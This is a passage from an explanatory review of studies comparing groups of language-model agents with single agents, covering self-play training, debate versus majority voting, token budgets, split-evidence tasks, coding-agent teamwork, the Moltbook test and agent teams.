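The stage at which reinforcement learning begins may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to a model still being trained on general text. Qu reports that this raised scores even when the model had many attempts, whereas the usual order, with training on worked solutions first, mostly sharpened what the model could already do. Qu argues that one can't say whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities without specifying what the model could do beforehand. The same applies to a group of agents, because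 a message may give one model an idea it lacks and another an idea it often produces alone.

### When interaction trains the agents

The groups discussed so far consist of models with fixed weights. If interaction also updates the agents' weights, it becomes more plausible that the group is developing new capabilities rather than finding solutions its models could already produce.

In the best-known example, from 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The rewards depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders, not on how the agents used the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and the hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move. Each strategy made the next one worth learning,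 since the seekers had little use for ramps until the hiders built barricades.

An agent making random moves could in principle have carried out any of these plans, but with negligible probability. After training, each agent had the skill in its own weights. The forty-step proof shows how large such a change can be. Working alone, a model that guesses each step almost never finishes the proof, while a model trained to be 99% reliable at each step usually does. No feasible amount of sampling from the original model would have produced the proof.

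To credit the interaction, one must also show that the agent would have learned less from the same amount of training without other learning agents. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this comparison. A version of Qwen3-4B learned team games by controlling one player among teammates that did not learn, controlling a whole team, or controlling both teams in self-play. In all three setups, its win rate on the training games rose from 56.7% to about 68% within 60 steps.

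With longer training, the model that controlled one player did best on games it had not practised. The model that controlled a whole team did as well on the training games, but its win rate on new games stalled at about 47%. With self-play, the win rate on new games reached 42.8% after 40 training steps, then collapsed near step 90, when the model began to write until it hit the length limit. In this case, training with fixed partners and opponents helped most. These win rates don't show whether the original model could have won with more attempts. Replaying the same games many times before and after training could test this.

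*GASP* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B through self-play guided by real programming problems and reported pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. The base model solved 13.55% of the test problems in one attempt and 29.68% within 20. Guided self-play did better than an unguided method on both measures. Twenty attempts are too few to show that an ability is new, because a model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt succeeds within 20 attempts only about 2% of the time. A gain in pass@20 could therefore come from making rare solutions more common.

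Training with other agents could still have an advantage over a fixed set of exercises, because nobody has to know the right order of lessons in advance. In hide-and-seek, the interaction produced the order of walls, ramps and hidden ramps. A teacher who already knew that order could perhaps have trained a single agent with scripted opponents. Learning through interaction fits the creation reading better than anything a group with fixed weights can do, although the ability then belongs to each trained agent as well as to the group.

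### Several voices in one model

The role-playing experiment assumes that one model normally reasons as one agent. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, question this for reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. On 8,262 problems, they compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with that of similar models without this training. They used another language model to count exchanges that resemble a conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, or an objection like "Wait, that can't be right".

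When reasoning of similar length was compared, DeepSeek-R1's was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. In the reasoning about one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five perspectives, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the real numbers.

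They also found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Strengthening this pattern while the model solved arithmetic puzzles raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8%. The experiment added no second agent or new information and left the weights unchanged, which suggests that much of the benefit of an exchange between agents can already be latent in one model.

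The evidence that conversation itself causes the improvement is weaker. Strengthening a random conversational pattern improved results by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. The surprise pattern also made the model check its results and abandon failed approaches more often, and a person can do both without imagining a second speaker.

Training experiments give somewhat better evidence. Kim and colleagues trained small models on either dialogues between several characters or single-voice solutions to the same problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. After 40 steps, the Qwen model trained on dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for the one trained on single-voice solutions. For Llama, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model that had neither kind of initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained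 one. Its output also came to contain more questions and conflicts of perspective, although it was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a follow-up to *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, describes robust reasoning as a social process "even when it occurs within a single mind". But the earlier paper takes no position on whether a model's reasoning text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. If the voices in the text count as separate agents, a lone reasoning model is already a small group, and comparing it with several models compares two groups. If they count as one agent, a single agent can propose, object and revise, so counting agents does little to show whether interaction took place. An experimenter can avoid this choice by varying more definite conditions: whether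 the voices share a context, run on the same weights and have the same information.

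## Groups against single agents on equal budgets

Developers often measure a group of language models against a single greedy pass, in which one model answers once, taking the most probable token at every step. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies to see how groups do against stronger comparators. Five of the nine also include a sampled baseline, in which one model answers several times and a fixed rule such as majority vote picks the result. These five studies contain 318 comparisons with both baselines. The group beat the greedy pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those its lead disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of these 53 leads over the greedy pass had been statistically clear.

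Across the nine studies, groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than sampled baselines or single agents held to the same limit on some resource. We can't infer from this how groups usually perform, because the studies are not a random sample. Six are sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, one supplies 180 of the 516 group configurations, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a search protocol. It also matters who runs the comparison. One method gained 8.9 points over the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but lost 2.4 points in a later audit.

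### What an equal budget means

A group can use more of several resources at once than a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore records six for each system: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Few experiments can hold all six equal, so researchers should say in advance which ones they will match.

Budgets often don't need to be exactly equal for a comparison to be useful. If a single agent matches a group while using no more of the declared resources, the group has no advantage, since a larger budget could only help the best single-agent method. To show an advantage, a group must beat a single agent that has at least as large a budget. A win over a single agent with a smaller budget is inconclusive. By this rule, 356 of the 516 configurations were not ahead of a suitable baseline, 51 were ahead and 109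 were undetermined. A group that beats one baseline may still not beat the best possible single agent.

Counting answers understates what a debate costs, because agents also have to read one another's messages. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and each reads only the others' latest answers. The debate then costs as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the share of an answer's token cost that the model writes rather than reads. Five agents that debate for three rounds write 15 answers, but if $r = 0.2$, they use as many tokens as 23 independent ones.

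### Debate against voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a majority vote over the debaters' first answers. In the debate, five copies of a model answered questions from seven standard tests, read one another's answers and revised their own. A majority vote over the revised answers then gave the group's final answer. The vote without debate skipped the reading and revising, so it used fewer resources. The table gives average accuracy in percent when every agent saw every answer.

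| Model | One agent | Vote of five | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Most of the gain from the first number to the third in each row comes from having five answers, and the debate then loses some of it. Comparing only those two numbers would therefore make debate look helpful. For Qwen, the loss comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and two rounds of debate lowered this to 76%. On the other six tests, Qwen averaged 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate. Llama still did 2.5 points worse with debate than with voting on those six.

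Choi and colleagues use a model that resembles drawing balls from an urn to explain why debate adds so little. Suppose an agent's urn has six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. After each round, it adds a matching ball for every answer it saw in that round, including its own. If five agents start with identical urns, they give an average of three right answers and two wrong ones, so each urn then has an average of nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, whenever the agents whose answers it sees are, on average, as accurate as it is.

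The theorem assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments behind them, although debate is supposed to make agents weigh those arguments. The assumption may still approximately hold for these models, because the five agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses a version in which debate can move accuracy up or down. Let $\tau_{i \to c}$ be the probability that an incorrect agent becomes correct in a round, and $\tau_{c \to i}$ the probability that a correct agent becomes incorrect. If both stay constant, a round lowers the agents' average accuracy whenever it is already above

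$$p^* = \frac{\tau_{i \to c}}{\tau_{i \to c} + \tau_{c \to i}}.$$

If agents correct 20% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones in each round of debate, their accuracy moves toward 67%. Agents that start at 60% gain two percentage points in the first round, while agents that start at 80% lose four. This is one reason why strong models may gain less from debate than weak ones.

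If an outside checker blocks nine in ten changes from right to wrong and lets every correction through, the threshold rises from 67% to 95%. Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect checker by letting agents keep any correct answer they produced. Qwen's average rose to 82.9% after five rounds, compared with 76.9% for ordinary voting. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because the voters had no checker. With one, they could have picked out a right answer whenever any of the five was right. When agents instead kept answers that matched the majority, which requires no outside knowledge, the average after two rounds was about 76%, no better than voting.

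In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds each. They scored 56.7%, 1.5 points below voting with the same number of tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above, so debate may have done slightly better or somewhat worse than voting. All five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 16.4% of debates, compared with 2.4% when five answers were independent. This is a practical drawback because users may take agreement as a sign that an answer is reliable.

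Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that combining Llama with a Qwen model improved voting by only 0.3 points, even though the models' errors became less alike, which should help. Choi and colleagues gave agents different personas instead. On medical questions, a group with personas including a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting. On school mathematics, a group including a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3% by debate and 93.7% by voting.

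These results count against the view that groups create new capabilities, at least for copies of one model given the same evidence and tested on standard questions. They also suggest that debate is often a poor way to reach solutions the model could already produce, since voting did as well or better with fewer tokens. The average difference could still be near zero if the group alone solved some problems and the single model alone solved as many others. To find out whether the single model could also solve the problems that only the group solved, researchers would have to sample it many more times on each.

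### Equal thinking time

Tran and Kiela use a data processing argument to predict that an ideal single agent does at least as well as a group. They also ran experiments on questions that require linking several facts, using four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent could spend the whole budget of thinking tokens in one call. The groups divided the same budget among agents that worked in sequence, took different roles, debated, or answered separately before a judge chose one of the answers.

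With 100 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 29.0% and the debaters 37.0%. With 500, the averages were 39.0% and 38.0%. At every budget above 100, the single agent's score was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Tran and Kiela attribute its lower score at 100 tokens to the budget being too small for useful reasoning. Their token count may also have helped the groups, because it excludes final answers, and agents that write answers for one another may get extra room to reason.

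These results are closer to a tie than to a win for single agents. With 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in debate on one of the two question sets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that groups were 0.7 points behind single agents on average across 96 comparisons from the study. Without the sequential groups, which work much like one agent thinking in stages, the remaining groups were 0.2 points ahead. The budgets were also not perfectly equal, because Gemini's visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit in a single call, while several calls produced more visible reasoning. None of this suggests that interaction gave the models an ability they lacked, and the differences are too small to show that working alone is better in general.

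### Why the task matters

Tasks that involve searching, using tools and responding to results produce much larger differences. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six sets of such tasks. They compared groups with a single agent that had the same tools and prompts and could take more steps to make up for working alone. The groups had four designs: agents that worked separately, agents that talked directly to one another, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the relative change in score for each task.

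| Task | Least successful group design | Most successful group design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70.0% | −39.1% |

In financial analysis, the single agent scored 34.9% and the group with a coordinator scored 63.1%. The group's agents could investigate different sources in parallel, while the single agent went through them one by one, often in too little depth. But agents that never read one another's work still scored 57% higher than the single agent when the program joined their reports. About 70% of the largest gain therefore didn't depend on conversation between the agents. One model could also conduct the searches in separate calls, so the result fits the accessibility reading and doesn't show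 that the exchange produced a new ability.

Groups did badly on the planning tasks for the opposite reason. To make an item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. In the coordinated group, the coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the item. The single agent scored 56.8%, the coordinated group 28.2% and the separate agents 17.0%, so interaction can make a solution harder to reach as well as easier.

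Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (November 2026) report a similar dependence on the task in *Language model teams as distributed systems*. They find that teams of language models follow classical laws of distributed computing, the study of many computers working together. Under Amdahl's law, a well-known law of this kind, if 80% of a job can be shared out, no number of workers can finish it more than five times faster than one worker could. Such laws describe how efficiently a team works, not whether its members could have found the answer alone.

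Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether the best group would do better or worse than a single agent in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task set. But each combination had only 20 tasks, and Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Chance can also exaggerate the pattern, because the group's gain looks larger when the single agent happens to do badly in a test and smaller when it happens to do well.

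In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (October 2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Another language model played the customer. In the group, one agent talked to the customer, a second used the database and a third gave advice on company policy. The three shared a budget four times what the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation. The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 points. In the two combinations where the rule predicted gains, the group lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a budget limit, the group at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

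A design flaw probably explains part of the loss. The agent that planned changes to the database never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of its orders were carried out exactly as written. A fix raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it. They also note that Kim and colleagues' single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the coordinated group 27.7, so the two systems used different amounts of computation despite having the same step limit. Their results are good evidence against this design but provide little evidence about whether better-organised groups could gain.

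Yang and Shi cite one possible exception to the usual results. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed groups cost up to ten times as much as a vote over five answers and mostly did worse, except on very hard mathematics questions. The view that groups create new capabilities most needs support on problems of this kind. However, many more than five samples would be needed to rule out that a single agent could already reach the solution.

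### When each agent has part of the answer

Groups have the clearest potential advantage when no agent has all the information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with questions about which of four candidates to choose. All five agents, again copies of Llama 3.1 8B, saw four criteria that favored the wrong candidate. Six other criteria together favored the right candidate, but each agent saw only two of them.

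| Set-up | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Five agents debating with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Vote over 30 separate answers with split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | none |

The debaters did much better than the voters, who also had only parts of the evidence. This doesn't show that sharing information helped, because the agents did better still in the third set-up, where each message was replaced by one about a different question. The irrelevant messages probably made them abandon the obvious wrong answer and choose more or less at random. An agent whose four colleagues all named the wrong candidate gave up that choice 63% of the time when the messages were irrelevant and only 4% of the time in the real debate. Every agent mentioned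 all its private evidence in just 6% of cases.

The model is small, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the results may not apply to the most capable models. The choice of comparison matters because the debate scored 17 points above voters with the same divided evidence but 74 points below a single agent with all of it. When the evidence can be combined, giving it all to one agent is the better option. If privacy rules prevent this, the voters are the fairer comparison.

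Stronger models have similar trouble with simpler tasks. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, asked 32 models to find a path through a small maze. Two copies of a model each received a map with about half the squares hidden and had to agree on every move. For comparison, one copy worked alone with both maps, which gave it the same information as the pair. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone. In one conversation, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row.

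Davidson and colleagues could close much of the gap by letting a stronger model begin the conversation before a weaker one took over. The weaker model did better after reading a well-organised start, even though its weights had not changed. This supports the accessibility reading, because a few earlier messages were enough to bring out an ability that the weaker model often failed to use on its own. However, the stronger model may already have worked out part of the solution, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the weaker model.

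*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more realistic version of the same problem, one that programmers face, by giving two agents different features to add to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies, could message each other at any time, and succeeded only if their combined changes passed the tests for both features. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

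Messages reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes but did not make the pairs more successful. Khatua and colleagues found vague or late messages, broken promises and wrong assumptions about what the other agent was doing. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warns that adding a certain section will cause a conflict, and the other replies that it will add the complete section. In a few cases, the agents divided the work or negotiated successfully without being told how. This behaviour is emergent in the ordinary sense, but the lone agent's results show that the task didn't require it.

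Agents sometimes don't help each other even when they know what to do. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten copies of a model exchange information they needed to complete tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told everyone to maximise the group's total revenue. The comparison was with a simple program that always asked for what it needed and shared what it had. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as this program, o3-mini 50% and the generally more capable o3 only 17%.

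To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program answered every request, groups of o3 agents reached 95% of the ideal result. When it made every request and the agents answered, they reached only 15%. So o3 could do the tasks but often failed to share information. A small reward for sharing improved the results of models with this problem. The experiment has no single-agent comparison, and a single agent that started with all the information wouldn't have needed to ask for any. Like Riedl's guessing game, the experiment measures how well agents cope with a division that the rules impose, so it doesn't show which of the two readings is correct.

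### Two million agents on Moltbook

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) suggests that bringing many agents together is not enough to create new abilities. Li and colleagues posted 2,158 very difficult questions on Moltbook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. At least one comment gave the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. Answering alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. Li and colleagues describe these as the two most capable and widely used models behind the platform's agents.

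The main reason is that 98.4% of the posts received no comments. Of the 35 questions that received comments, four (11.4%) had at least one correct comment, while the two models alone answered five (14.3%) and seven (20.0%) correctly. These differences could easily be due to chance. Most comments were superficial or irrelevant. When the researchers removed explicit answers from the comments and showed the remaining text to nine models, three did better, five did worse and one did the same.

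Li and colleagues then posted school mathematics problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Of the 103 problems, 93 received no reply from the platform's agents, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were correct. In an even simpler test, agents only had to continue a count. Of the 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only six of the 17 replies continued the count correctly.

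The test shows that many capable agents don't make a capable group if they rarely respond to one another. It provides little evidence about what happens when they do, because they did so in hardly any of the discussions. The 11 correct answers suggest that individual agents can combine information from several sources, which a single agent reading the same facts could also do.

### Large teams in late 2026

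OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer a lead agent that can start other agents, give each one part of a task and assemble their work. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, October 2026) compares such teams with single agents on building complete software applications. Vals AI tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as one agent running the same model. The difference in score between team and single agent was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort.

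Vals AI concludes that a team can improve results, but that asking one agent to reason harder is also worth considering. If one agent can get the same improvement by reasoning more, the model could already reach the solution with a larger budget. The experiment compares teams with single agents at the same reasoning setting, not at the same total cost, so even a clear gain for teams would not be enough to show that interaction between the agents caused it.

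Better organisation can also reduce a team's costs, but that doesn't mean a team is necessary. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how the coding company Cursor had an older and a newer swarm of agents build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The newer swarm coordinated better and achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Since both systems were swarms, the comparison shows the value of better coordination within a team but doesn't show what one agent could have done with the same money.

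Teams have also begun to receive credit for new mathematics. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached a proposed solution to a major problem in 88 hours, building on earlier human research. This is more impressive than any of the test scores above, but it does not by itself establish the creation reading. Elapsed time is a poor measure of total computation because many agents can work at once. A single agent with the same tools and notes might reach the same proof after weeks of work. The case for a created capability would be much stronger if a single agent failed repeatedly with as much computation, and if the model gave almost no probability to the decisive step until another agent's message suggested it.
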